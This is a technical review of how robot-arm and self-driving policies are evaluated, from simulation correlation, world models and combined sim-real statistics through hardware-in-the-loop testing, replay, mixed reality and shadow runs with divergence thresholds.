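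The average rank correlation with the real results was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. The individual correlations varied widely. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the correct order when the wording changed, but its rank correlation was zero when the lighting and image quality changed, because it ranked the worst real-world policy second. REALM and VLA-Arena each identified the best policy for three of the four kinds of change, so a developer who only wanted the best policy might have done equally well with either, despite VLA-Arena's lower average.

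The study also examined whether policies failed for the same reasons in simulation as in reality. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects reduced performance most, followed by a changed layout. REALM reproduced that pattern, but in VLA-Arena the changed layout reduced performance most and unfamiliar objects had a much smaller effect. The simulators that ranked the policies more accurately also came closer to the real pattern of failures, but with only three simulators, this may not hold generally.

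To improve the best simulator further, the researchers gave each policy a little extra training on data from REALM before scoring it there. The average rank correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875, and the MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015. A policy trained on real images may do badly in a simulator just because the simulated images look different, and a little extra training removes that handicap. The researchers warn that too much of it lets a policy fit fixed movements and hides how well it generalises. The extra training also means that testers are no longer scoring exactly the network they intend to run on the robot.

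Some correlations compare tasks rather than policies. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real results for the company's benchmark, based on a single policy, one of the company's own models, on eight tasks. The figure therefore measures whether tasks that were hard for that policy in reality were also hard for it in simulation. It is no evidence of whether the benchmark would rank two policies correctly. The 0.84 also comes from scores that give credit for partial progress. The correlation for complete success was 0.74.

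Simulated and real success rates agreed closely on five simpler tasks, with a correlation of 0.96, but not on three precision tasks. The policy placed a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real trials but never in simulation, where a failed attempt tended to fold the glasses' legs and leave them in a position the policy could not handle. The agreement on the simpler tasks was also partly superficial. The policy moved a spoon into a bowl in every real trial and 80% of simulated ones, but it usually picked up the real spoon on the first attempt and needed about ten attempts in simulation. Success rates do not capture that difference, which would matter a great deal in a warehouse that measures output in cartons per hour.

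### Learned world models

A *learned world model* is a simulator that replaces hand-written physics with a neural network that has learned from recordings how the camera picture changes after each action. Testing a policy in it is closed-loop, because the policy chooses an action based on a generated picture, the model generates the next picture based on that action, and the cycle repeats.

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained such a model on about 600 recorded episodes per task, which one person collected in roughly six hours. One network compresses each picture into a small grid of numbers. Another predicts the next grid from recent grids and the robot's actions, and a decoder turns the prediction back into a picture.

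Wang and colleagues compared their model with a real two-armed robot on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope, placing a mug and sweeping a pile of pieces into a tray. They tested four kinds of policy, saved at several stages of training, running each from 20 matched starting positions. They report strong positive correlations between simulated and real scores on every task. Scores tended to be slightly higher in the model than in reality on all but the block task, whereas Sato and colleagues found the opposite bias, so there is no standard correction for a simulated success rate.

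The main attraction of world models is that they make it easier to test a wide range of situations. An engineer who wants to add a torn carton to an ordinary simulator has to model its shape, weight and stiffness. With a world model, a picture or a written description may be enough. Wang and colleagues note that Google DeepMind has used its video model Veo to evaluate its Gemini Robotics policies, both in ordinary situations and in ones unlike their training data. Waymo's World Model applies the approach to driving, where the most important situations, such as a sofa falling from a lorry at night, are often too rare to wait for and too dangerous to stage.

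A simulator can generate realistic pictures that show incorrect physics. Each generated picture becomes part of the input for the next, so errors can build up. When Wang and colleagues ran four other world models for about 19 seconds on the same tasks, robot arms drifted out of position, objects moved incorrectly and small details disappeared. They made their own model more stable by adding a little noise to its input during training, so that it learned to handle imperfect pictures.

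The warehouse arm could also be tested in a world model trained on the active version's recordings. In nearly all of them, a gripper closes on a carton and the carton rises. If the candidate closes its gripper a centimetre too far to the left, the model may still show the carton rising, because that is what usually happens in the recordings. The candidate's harder grip could also look harmless in every generated run, because the active version grips too gently to crush cartons and camera images don't show force. An engineer who suspected the physics in an ordinary simulator could at least check the friction coefficient, but a video model has no such number to inspect.

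The evidence for world models is weakest for unfamiliar situations, where developers would most like to use them. Wang and colleagues drew their 20 starting positions from the same distribution as the model's training data, so their correlations apply to familiar situations. Unfamiliar situations rarely have a real trial to compare with the model's forecast. Developers can collect some of the missing evidence by staging less dangerous cases, such as a wet carton in low sunlight. If the model forecasts those badly, its forecast for a sofa on the motorway deserves little trust.

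### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

If a simulator's bias can go either way, developers can measure it with a few real trials and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. It needs a small number n of paired trials and a large number N of extra simulated ones. Write Y for a real score and f for a simulated score. The estimate of real performance is

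(average of f over the N extra trials) + (average of Y − f over the n pairs).

Suppose the candidate succeeds in 82% of 5,000 simulated trials. In 50 further pairs of simulated and real trials, it succeeds in 80% of the simulated trials and 70% of the real ones. The simulator appears to overestimate the success rate by 10 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 0.82 + (0.70 − 0.80) = 0.72.

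The 50 starting positions in the paired trials were slightly harder than usual in simulation, with 80% success against 82% in the large sample. If they were also harder in reality, the 70% success rate from the real trials is a little too low. To correct for this, the method raises it by two points to 72%.

Whether that adjustment helps depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. The table shows two ways the same 50 pairs could have turned out.

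| Result of a pair | Outcomes mostly agree | Outcomes unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 35 | 28 |
| Only the simulated trial succeeds | 5 | 12 |
| Only the real trial succeeds | 0 | 7 |
| Both fail | 10 | 3 |

Each column has 40 simulated successes and 35 real ones, so the estimate is 0.72 in both cases. Its accuracy is very different. The variance of the estimate is

Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N,

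compared with Var(Y)/n for the real trials alone. Fifty real trials have a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. When the outcomes mostly agree, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 4.3 points, which would otherwise take about 115 real trials. When they are unrelated, the standard error rises to 8.6 points, and the developers would have done better to ignore the simulator.

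When N is large, the method helps only if Var(Y − f) is smaller than Var(Y). This is equivalent to ρ > σ_f / (2σ_Y), where σ is a standard deviation and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores across individual pairs. If real and simulated scores vary equally, the correlation must exceed 0.5. Running more simulations does not remove this requirement. In the favourable column, infinitely many would lower the standard error only from 4.28 to 4.24 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs.

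Badithela and colleagues tried the method on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested how well it handled other objects. With 60 pairs and 700 extra simulations, the average width of a 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16, which reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25%. They also tested π₀, a general-purpose robot model, after further training on seven objects. For this policy, the reduction was more than 20%, and the correlation between paired scores was 0.59.

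Based on the variances alone, the expected savings would be larger, at roughly 48% and 35%. Part of the difference is probably due to the intervals' stronger guarantee. They remain valid for a small number of trials and assume nothing about how the scores are distributed, except that they lie between 0 and 1. Badithela and colleagues also tested a method with a weaker guarantee, using one version of the simulator in place of reality so that they could estimate the true value well. At the 90% level, this method gave narrower intervals than the "real" trials alone, but they could miss the true value more often as the amount of simulated data grew.

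Every guarantee of this kind assumes that the pairs and the extra simulations come from the same mix of situations. This was only approximately true here, because the extra objects came from a separate collection of 3D models. The second policy averaged 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.77 on the extra ones. Applying the formula to the published averages gives an estimate of about 0.78, but the policy's real average was 0.825. The pairs show the simulator's bias on the objects they include, but they cannot correct for a different and perhaps harder set of objects. Fifty or sixty pairs also provide little evidence about rare failures, which need separate statistical bounds.

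### Why agreement across policies is not enough

Even if a simulator's results correlate with real results at r = 0.95 across policies, it may not reduce the number of real trials needed. That correlation compares each policy's average results, in which chance differences between individual trials largely cancel out. Any reduction depends on whether the same trials of a given policy fail in both simulation and reality.

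Even a perfect simulator can fail that test. Suppose small, uncontrollable variations mean that the warehouse arm lifts a carton 90% of the time from half of the starting positions and 50% of the time from the other half, and the simulator has the same probabilities. With enough trials, its success rate will match the real one for this policy and every other, so r across policies will be close to 1. But chance affects each real trial and its simulated counterpart independently, so the correlation between single paired trials is only 0.19. The variance of Y − f is 0.34, compared with 0.21 for the real scores alone, so combining single trials makes the estimate worse.

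If the developers run the simulator many times from each paired starting position and use the average as f, the variance of Y − f falls to 0.17, and they need about a fifth fewer real trials. Badithela and colleagues also averaged simulator scores, using runs from 20 points within a 2-centimetre square for each real starting position. They gave the policy the same random seed in both settings so that its random choices would differ less. For the policy trained on the tomato, they averaged 5 real runs and 100 simulated runs for each object. The correlations they report are therefore probably higher than single trials would have given.

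The correlation also depends on the mix of starting positions. When Badithela and colleagues tested π₀ from four positions, one of which was hard both in reality and in simulation, the correlation was 0.59. When they left out the hard position, it fell to about −0.05. The average scores were still fairly close, at 0.98 in reality and 0.93 in simulation, but almost every real trial succeeded, and the simulator did not predict the few failures. The variance of Y − f was twice that of the real scores, and the method saved no real trials.

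This is a problem for developers who want to test an upgrade to a policy that already works well, because most of its trials will succeed, which may leave little variation to predict. They can check for this before committing to a large simulation by estimating both variances from a modest set of pairs. The pairs need to come from real trials of the candidate rather than the active version, because the simulator's error may be different for a harder grip. Developers therefore need a safe place to run those trials.

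## Tests between pure simulation and live operation

Between simulation and live operation, developers can replace the modelled parts of a test with real ones a few at a time, or feed the test recordings of real operation, while the active version keeps running the warehouse. Each change removes some error, but it may also make the test misleading or dangerous in a new way.

The names of these tests don't reliably show which parts are simulated. "Hardware in the loop", for example, may mean that the brake is real, or that a real computer is fed simulated images. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) sorts 235 driving studies by which of six components were simulated: the road and weather, other road users, sensing, localisation, the vehicle's motion, and the computer with its software. Only 48 studies simulated the scene, the sensing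 and the control together. The rest used many different mixtures, 37 of which appeared in only one study each. The tests for the warehouse arm might be set up as follows.

| Test | What is real | What is modelled or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | The candidate and the programs around it | The arm, its computer, the cameras, the cartons and the people |
| Hardware in the loop | Those programs, the arm's controller and perhaps the gripper | Most of the warehouse |
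| Log replay | Images and forces recorded under the active version | Any response to the candidate |
| Digital twin | Current measurements from the arm and the site | Whatever follows from the candidate's actions |
| Mixed reality | The arm, its motors and most of the camera picture | Objects or people drawn into the picture |
| Closed test site | Everything on the site | Everything the testers did not bring |

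### Software and hardware in the loop

In software-in-the-loop testing, the candidate runs with the production planner, messaging software and safety program, so testers no longer have to guess how they behave together, but the simulation's errors in physics and sensing remain.

Timing is only partly realistic in these tests. The programs exchange messages and compete for the processor, but Singh and colleagues point out that a desktop computer cannot show how the robot's computer interrupts one task for another or slows down under load. Simulators that do not share a clock can add pauses or change the order of events, so a tester may spend a week investigating a fault that exists only in the test. Because these tests run production software, a password or network bridge left in place can also let a test with a simulated arm reach a live service.

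With hardware in the loop, testers can measure how long a controller takes to respond and what it does when a cable fails, but the surroundings are still mostly simulated, and a gripper touches only what is on the bench. For cars, *From Code to Road* (2026) reviews benches that hold a whole vehicle on a dynamometer and either stimulate its real sensors over the air or inject sensor data directly. Injecting data bypasses the sensors, so it cannot reveal faults in them.

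When testing moves to hardware, a message can cause physical damage or injury, even if the code stays the same. Suppose a network fault delays the command to lower the gripper until the arm has swung towards the conveyor. In a software test, the simulated gripper sinks into the simulated conveyor, and the tester resets the program. With hardware in the loop, the same late message drives a powered gripper into the bench or someone's hand.

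A robot arm needs a way to stop that does not depend on the software under test. A stop command sent through the usual messaging software may wait in the queue behind the commands it should cancel. If the queue is blocked for half a second, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 50 centimetres before it begins to brake. If a relay wired directly to a force sensor or a button cuts the motor power within 20 milliseconds, the arm begins to brake within 2 centimetres.

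Singh and colleagues recommend several checks for this hand-over. Testers should send stale commands and delay others on purpose, time the relay's response, and confirm that the system does not silently restore power when it recovers. The last check is easy to forget, but an arm that stops correctly can still cause an accident if it carries out queued commands after a reset.

### Why replay breaks down

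Logs from the active version contain things that simulators imitate badly, such as glare, dust on the lens and sensor errors that share a cause. Replaying them to the candidate removes most of the sensing error for the situations they cover, without moving a machine. But the recordings have to suit the candidate's sensors, so old images may be of little use if the candidate has a new camera. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that reusing driving data reduces the need for new driving only if the data does not have to come from the final hardware.

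The larger problem is that every recorded image shows the results of the active version's actions. In a log from the warehouse arm, the gripper reaches the carton, pauses while the arm takes a second image, and corrects its position. The candidate would have closed the gripper during that pause, so from then on the log shows an untouched carton that the candidate would already have lifted or knocked over. The replay is good evidence about the candidate's choice at the moment the two versions first act differently, but it becomes steadily worse evidence after that.

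Driving simulators often let the tested car move freely while all other traffic follows the recording. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this setup in *ReactSim-Bench*, using 2,636 recorded traffic scenes. In each, they gave the car a plausible path that differed from the original, such as another turn, a lane change or a different speed. With the other vehicles replayed from the log, the car was in a collision in 83% of the scenes. The researchers had picked scenes that would produce conflicts, so the figure does not estimate how often replay fails in general. They had also required that the other drivers could reasonably avoid each conflict, so a tester who blamed the car for all the collisions would be wrong about many of them.

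Replay can also make a candidate look safer than it is. Suppose a recorded driver braked because the original car cut in. If the candidate stays in its lane and merges a little later, the recorded driver still brakes even though no car has cut in, and the candidate merges into a large gap that a real driver might not have left.

Some developers still prefer replay for training. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes a policy whose reward is based on a recorded expert driver. If the other vehicles reacted to the policy, the expert's path might no longer suit the traffic, and the reward would not be meaningful. That is a good reason to train on replayed traffic, but it does not make the traffic more realistic in a test.

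### Reactive re-simulation

In *reactive re-simulation*, only the opening scene comes from the log. A program simulates how everyone else responds to the candidate and generates the images the candidate's cameras would capture from its new position. Both steps introduce errors.

The traffic models in *ReactSim-Bench* reacted to the tested car, though imperfectly. When the surrounding vehicles replayed recorded traffic, an average of 0.98 of them per scene were at fault in a collision with the tested car. Four of the six learned models reduced this to between 0.14 and 0.15, while the worst reduced it only to 0.62. A model's resemblance to recorded traffic did not reliably predict how well it would react. SMART had 0.01 such collisions per scene when it controlled every vehicle, including the tested car, because it could coordinate them all. The figure rose to 0.14 when it no longer controlled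 the tested car. SMART also broke the benchmark's limits on physically possible acceleration at a rate of 9.7%, compared with 0.2% for replayed traffic, so a system could pass a test because the car in front of it moved in a way no real car can.

Errors in the rebuilt images can also affect how the candidate drives. Once it leaves the recorded path, it sees sides of other vehicles that the original cameras never captured, and older methods fill these in with distorted shapes. Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, generated a complete 3D vehicle from a single recorded image to replace the incomplete one. They ran the same driving policy with each version in scenes rebuilt from nine recordings, keeping the other vehicle's movements the same. The policy avoided a collision in 12 of 54 runs with the incomplete vehicle and in 34 of 54 with the complete one. A test using only the older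 images would therefore have made the policy look much worse because of a rendering fault. The experiment does not show which rate is closer to how the policy would perform in a real car.

### Digital twins, mixed reality and closed test sites

Telemetry keeps a digital twin up to date. If the arm's sensors show that cartons slip more in June than they did in January, an engineer can lower the friction in the twin before testing the candidate. This reduces the mismatch that develops as conditions change. If the candidate grips harder than the active version, however, the twin's response is still a guess, because its data come from the active version. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that calling a model a digital twin does not establish that it matches its original. They also note that twins differ in the direction in which data flows. When a candidate is being tested, data should flow only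 from the arm to the twin, because an experiment that can send commands back may move the live arm.

In a mixed-reality test, a real machine drives or reaches in an empty space while a computer tracks its position and draws selected objects into its camera picture. In a related set-up called *vehicle in the loop*, a real car receives an entirely simulated picture. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines simulation with physical robots because the simulator supplies many varied scenarios and the robots supply real-world uncertainty. In *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, Zhang, Badakis and colleagues (2025) use scaled-down cars because full-size vehicles are expensive and need a lot of room.

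Testers could put a virtual hand in the warehouse arm's path and see whether the arm slows down, without risking a real one. They could not test a grasp this way, because a virtual carton has no weight and cannot slip or crumple. The method also creates a new danger, because a powered machine is reacting to things that bystanders cannot see. An arm that swings away from a virtual hand may hit a real post, so operators have to clear enough space for its evasive movements as well as its planned ones.

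On a closed test site, objects and contacts are physical, but testers decide which ones are there. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes the result as realistic data from a strongly simplified environment. Fidelity is therefore high, but coverage is low. Some objects are also stand-ins, which Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021) classify separately as "emulated" in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*. Their example is a car-sized balloon, which may look different to a sensor than a real car does. Collisions on the site are also real, whether the candidate or the test plan is at fault.

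### Four set-ups compared on one small car

Few studies have run the same driving system through several of these tests and compared each with the physical result. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) did so with a Donkey Car, a small open-source vehicle used in research. The car carried a camera and a depth sensor with a range of 5 metres, and four motion-capture cameras tracked its position. The study compared software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality tests with ordinary driving on indoor tracks. Virtual obstacles stood in the same places as the physical ones.

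The study tested two driving systems. The *end-to-end* system was a neural network called Dave-2, trained on 50 laps of real driving in the first room, that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The *modular* system grouped points from the depth sensor to find obstacles, planned a path around them and then followed it. The easy course had two obstacles, both on straight sections where they were visible well in advance. The hard course, in the same room, had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. A second room had a different track, floor and background.

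The researchers counted a run as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left the track. They also measured how far each path was from the physical one using the *Fréchet distance*, which is the length of the shortest lead that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back. The table gives failures, with the average path distance in metres in brackets.

| System and course | Physical | Software in the loop | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
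|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 (0.53) | 0 of 5 (0.43) | 0 of 5 (0.27) |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (3.25) | 5 of 5 (3.55) | 0 of 5 (0.30) |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 (3.73) | – | 3 of 3 (0.40) |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 (0.31) | 0 of 5 (0.32) | 0 of 5 (0.19) |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 (1.37) | 2 of 8 (1.49) | 4 of 8 (0.84) |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 (0.37) | – | 0 of 3 (0.15) |

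Mixed reality came closest to the real car's path in every row of the table and matched every failure count. Software in the loop predicted that the end-to-end system would fail on the hard course, but the real car completed it every time. It also predicted that the same system would succeed in the new room, where the real car left the track every time.

To find out why the modular system failed on the hard course, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight physical runs and all eight simulated ones, and the distance between the simulated and physical paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The failures therefore came from errors in detecting the obstacles, which had not shown up in simulation because the simulator's depth readings were clean.

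In a separate set of trials, the researchers sent identical commands to the simulated and physical cars to compare how they moved. The physical car turned left with a radius of 1.79 metres, and the simulated car's radius was 0.81 metres smaller. For right turns the difference was only 0.16 metres. The researchers suspect that someone had calibrated the digital twin on right turns. Vehicle in the loop reproduced both radii almost exactly, but it used the same physical car, so this mainly shows that the set-up did not disturb the steering. It was less accurate on braking distance, which was 18 centimetres in ordinary driving. The distance was 2 centimetres shorter in simulation and 5 centimetres longer with vehicle in the loop. The researchers left mixed reality out of these trials because it moves the same car in the same way.

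For perception, they compared pictures using twelve measures of image similarity. On one measure, where identical images score 1, the fully simulated pictures of obstacles scored 0.21 and the mixed ones 0.93. Average depth error fell from about 11 centimetres in the simulated pictures to 4 in the mixed ones. High scores are expected for mixed pictures because most of each picture comes from the real camera. A harder test is whether the drawn obstacle appears where the real one would. For a single obstacle 120 centimetres ahead, the two outlines overlapped by 90%, but for two obstacles side by side at 160 centimetres, the overlap was only 29%. Mixed reality could therefore badly misplace distant objects near the edge of the view.

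The study supports mixed reality only for this car, these tracks and this simulator, which its users concede is not fully photorealistic. The samples are small. In the modular system's sixteen hard runs, vehicle in the loop and mixed reality had six failures between them, split 2 and 4. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 60% of the time. The end-to-end results are much clearer, with 5 failures in 5 runs against none. To keep the comparison fair, the driving software ran on a workstation in every set-up, so the study could not have found a timing fault in an on-board computer.

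### How Waymo describes its own testing

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, described its testing practice at a 2021 workshop summarised in *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (Bocchino, Nordmann and colleagues, 2022). The company reported that it had by then staged more than 40,000 different scenarios on private tracks and driven 20 million autonomous miles on public roads in 25 cities. It also said that it automatically simulated millions of miles of recorded driving with each new release candidate.

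Waymo says it uses results from one kind of test in others. Engineers can add a rare event from the road to the track programme, and they use behaviour on the road to check the simulator. They also run logs both open-loop, one recorded moment at a time, and closed-loop, starting at a chosen moment and continuing with simulated data. Automatic analysers pick out the cases worth looking at, because people could not inspect them all. Waymo describes how it divides the work between tests, but its account includes no figures for how often results in simulation or on the track correctly predicted what happened on the road.

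### Whether the stages form a ladder

A more realistic test may not make the less realistic ones unnecessary. In the small-car study, vehicle-in-the-loop testing replaced the simulated car with a real one, yet on the hard course both driving systems ended up slightly farther from the physical path than in pure software. Most of the trouble came from the simulated images, which this test still used.

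A simulator can reproduce software races on demand, but a trial on a closed site can miss them. Suppose the candidate crushes a carton only when two messages arrive in the wrong order, which happens once in 10,000 lifts. A trial of 500 lifts would miss the fault 95% of the time. If the fault did occur, staff would see a crushed carton, and a log of positions and forces might be just as consistent with a weak carton. They could not tell which was the cause unless someone had recorded when each message arrived.

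Steimle and colleagues propose choosing a set-up for each test case. They first ask which combinations of real, emulated and simulated parts would give a sufficiently valid result, and only then consider time and cost. A simple model of a car's motion may be enough for one test case, while another needs a more detailed model. They insist that validity should never be traded for lower cost. The method's weakness is that it still relies on expert judgement, because accepted measures of validity do not yet exist for every kind of model. They also cite Antkiewicz and colleagues, who ran six scenarios in simulation, in mixed reality, and on a closed course with dummies and with real road users, and recommended combining these methods.

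XITASO, a software company on the same panel as Waymo, described a similar approach to testing robots that pick objects from bins. It favours simple simulations or stand-ins for hardware in automated tests during development, and sometimes a separate rig for the sensor that recognises the objects. Acceptance tests usually involve the complete robot.

Developers still have good reason to run the harmless tests first, since a fault found in a software test cannot injure anyone. But this order only limits the danger; it does not reflect how strong each test's evidence is. If developers change the code to fix a fault found in a hardware test, the earlier software test results are for a different program.

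## Shadow runs: how a candidate is tested on live inputs without control

In a shadow run, engineers send the candidate the same live camera and sensor inputs that the active version receives as it picks cartons. The candidate works out what it would do, and the engineers record the proposal but do not carry it out. A person may take the place of the active version, as when a car's software proposes braking while the owner drives. Engineers also call a shadow run "shadow mode", "shadow deployment" or "ghost mode".

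In log replay, a tester can pause the recording or play it at half speed for a slow candidate. A shadow run moves at the pace of the warehouse, so the tester can see when the candidate's proposals come too late to use.

The new version acts in a canary release and in an A/B test, in which a company gives two versions to different groups and compares the results. A shadow run produces only the candidate's proposals, so there are no results of its actions to compare. Qin and colleagues pair shadow runs with canary traffic in a list of software equivalents, which could mislead readers, although they define the shadowed candidate as having no control. The similarly named "digital shadow" is a data model that follows a machine's state and sends nothing back, and it need not involve a candidate.

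Some tests combine a shadow run with limited activation. *Validation of vehicles with automated features through the detection of behavioral differences* (2023) presents a framework called Shadow System, which captures the commands of a human driver and an automated system separately and looks for differences. Within a defined safety range, however, both can execute their commands, and the driver can take over at any time. Because the automated system can affect how the vehicle moves, the test is closer to limited activation than to a pure shadow run.

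### From live input to proposal

The candidate has to receive everything it would receive if it were in control, including camera images, joint angles, force readings and the planner's request for a particular carton. Engineers should copy these inputs before the active version processes them. If the active version crops each image to the part it needs, for example, the crop may remove something the candidate would have used.

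Shadow runs need extra care when the candidate policy has a memory. The warehouse candidate would close the gripper while the active version pauses for its second image. If the candidate remembers its proposal as a completed action, it will treat the carton as held while the live images still show it on the shelf. The test itself will then partly cause any later disagreements about that carton. Engineers can instead record the active version's action in the candidate's memory. They can also compare the versions only until they first differ, then restart the candidate at the next carton.

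In a shadow run, none of the candidate's commands may reach the motors. *EDGAR* (Karle, Betz and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Technical University of Munich ensures this on a research vehicle, a converted Volkswagen van. In the van's "measurement driving" mode, the sensors and computers are on, but every interface to the actuators is electronically disconnected. Researchers can then record data or run the driving software in what they call ghost mode.

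Engineers cannot disconnect the warehouse arm's motors in the same way, because the active version needs them. They have to block only the candidate's path to the motors, for example by running the candidate on a separate computer that receives data but has no connection back. The software that Qin and colleagues built keeps candidates on a separate list from the active skills available to the planner, the program that assigns tasks, so that the planner cannot call a candidate by mistake. This separation is especially important because Qin and colleagues would also shadow-run some candidates they consider unfit for activation, to learn from them.

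Other outputs need blocking too. If the candidate reports "carton picked" to the stock system, the warehouse will lose track of a carton that is still on the shelf.

A candidate can also interfere without sending commands, by using processor time or network capacity that the active version needs. Karle and colleagues warn that the van's combined sensor data could overload its network or delay urgent messages. When they described the network, it did not yet guarantee delivery times, although its central switch could prioritize urgent traffic. In a shadow run, the active version's traffic should have priority. If capacity runs out, the system should drop the candidate's copy of an image and log the omission. Without that record, reviewers may blame the candidate for missing a carton in an image it never received.

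Engineers then have to match proposals from the same moment. Huang, Chen and Yang (2023), in *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving*, explain that sensors need a common clock and a shared trigger signal. For example, a laser scanner's pulse might trigger a camera's exposure. EDGAR has a master clock, but its cameras and laser scanners do not support simultaneous triggering, and their readings can be up to 25 milliseconds apart. At 30 kilometres per hour, the van travels about 20 centimetres in that time.

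That mismatch is part of the real input, so a shadow run should pass it to the candidate unchanged. But a timing error in the record of proposals is a fault in the test, and it can make two identical paths appear to diverge.

### Measuring divergence

Qin and colleagues write the divergence at time t as d(y_old, y_new), where y_old and y_new are the outputs of the active version and the candidate, and d measures how different they are. The right choice of d depends on what the versions output.

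If both versions propose a path for the gripper, testers can use the average distance between the paths:

D_path = (1/K) Σₖ ‖p̂ₖ − pₖ‖.

Here K is the number of future moments compared, pₖ is the gripper's position at moment k in the active version's plan, and p̂ₖ is its position in the candidate's plan. When a person is in control, there is usually no plan to compare against, so testers have to wait and use the path the person took.

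Because D_path is an average, it can hide a large difference at a single point. If two paths agree at nine of ten points and are 10 centimetres apart at the last, D_path is only 1 centimetre, but the last point may be where the gripper meets the carton. Recording the largest distance as well solves this. D_path also combines differences in route and speed. If both versions move the gripper along the same straight line, the active version at 0.5 metres per second and the candidate at 0.6, D_path over ten evenly spaced moments in one second is 5.5 centimetres. The Fréchet distance, which the small-car study used, ignores speed and would be zero if both completed the same route. The warehouse needs both D_path and the Fréchet distance for a candidate whose main advantage is speed.

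For a discrete choice, such as whether to grip a carton from above, grip it from the side or leave it for a worker, the simplest measure is

D_choice = 0 if the choices match, and 1 if they differ.

Testers can give some differences more weight than others, since gripping a torn carton that the active version would leave alone matters more than gripping a sound one from another side. If the versions assign a probability to each option, half the sum of the absolute differences gives the total variation distance:

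D_prob = ½ Σₐ |p̂(a) − p(a)|.

One measure can be high while the other is low. Suppose the active version gives "above" 51% and "side" 49%, and the candidate gives them 49% and 51%. The choices differ, so D_choice is 1, but D_prob is only 0.02. If instead the active version gives "above" 95% and the candidate gives it 55%, D_choice is 0 and D_prob is 0.40. The candidate is much less certain than the active version, and a slightly worse image might change its choice.

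Neither measure shows whether a proposal is safe, so testers also check each proposal against fixed limits. If the limit on grip force is 40 newtons, a proposal to grip with 45 newtons violates it, even if both versions propose the same force. The warehouse would have to set such a limit before the run.

Qin and colleagues record divergence in the outputs, in the safety signals the versions trigger, and in the wider trace of the run, which may include how long a skill took and how often it retried. They could collect such traces because their shadow runs took place in a simulator. A real arm never carries out the shadow candidate's grasp, so there are no retries to compare, but engineers can still measure how long the candidate took to produce a proposal.

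### Thresholds and review

Reviewers can't check every proposal, so testers store only the cases whose divergence crosses a threshold. Suppose the arm makes 10,000 decisions a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each stored case. The invented figures below illustrate the trade-off.

| Threshold for D_path | Cases stored | Candidate wrong | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 centimetre | 3,000 | 24 | 100 hours |
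| 5 centimetres | 300 | 15 | 10 hours |
| 15 centimetres | 30 | 5 | 1 hour |

With the lowest threshold, only one in every 125 cases that reviewers check is an error, so they will probably hurry. A manager might also reject a good candidate because it "disagrees" 30% of the time. The highest threshold makes the work easy but misses 19 of the 24 errors, because a grip that is only 2 centimetres off may still drop a wet carton. A single threshold is rarely enough, so testers can set a strict one for the last few centimetres before contact and a loose one for movement through empty space.

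Any threshold can miss differences that are small but consistent. If the candidate always aims 4 centimetres to the left of the active version, the difference never exceeds a 5-centimetre limit. Testers would notice the shift at once if they also averaged the differences, counting left as negative and right as positive.

Qin and colleagues had a similar problem in the compatibility check that comes before their shadow run. One faulty candidate raised the anomaly rate by 0.04, just under the threshold of 0.05, and passed. With another, the score for recovery from failure fell from 0.82 to 0.76, which was within the tolerance. Later stages caught both. Stricter thresholds might have caught them earlier, but Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they would also have rejected more good candidates. They set the thresholds before the evaluation, using two good and two faulty candidates for each skill,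 and did not change them during it. This is better than adjusting a threshold after seeing which candidates it rejects, but four examples per skill are not many, and Qin and colleagues suggest that more would help.

A stored case should include the seconds before and after the disagreement, both proposals and what actually happened. Karle and colleagues describe a related selection process for EDGAR's test drives, which focuses on uploading situations that the software cannot solve, that the simulation does not cover, or that are rare in the data used for further development. They turn complex interactions with other road users into simplified scenarios for testing decisions and planning, and send perception problems to the hardware-in-the-loop simulator. Engineers could send disagreements from a shadow run back to the simulator in the same way.

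When the two versions disagree, someone still has to decide which proposal was better, because the active version may be the one that was wrong. Reviewers who don't know which version made each proposal are less likely to favour the familiar one. Grouping similar cases also saves time, since a hundred disagreements about shiny film may have a single cause.

### What 200 disagreements in 10,000 can show

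Suppose the two versions of the warehouse system choose whether to grip a carton from above, grip it from the side or leave it for a worker. They disagree on 200 of 10,000 decisions, and reviewers find the candidate wrong in 10 of those 200.

Reviewers checked only the 200 decisions on which the two versions disagreed, and they found the candidate wrong in 10 of them, or 5%. Those 10 errors are 0.1% of all 10,000 decisions, but the candidate's overall error rate may be higher, because both versions may have made the same bad choice in some of the 9,800 cases that reviewers did not check.

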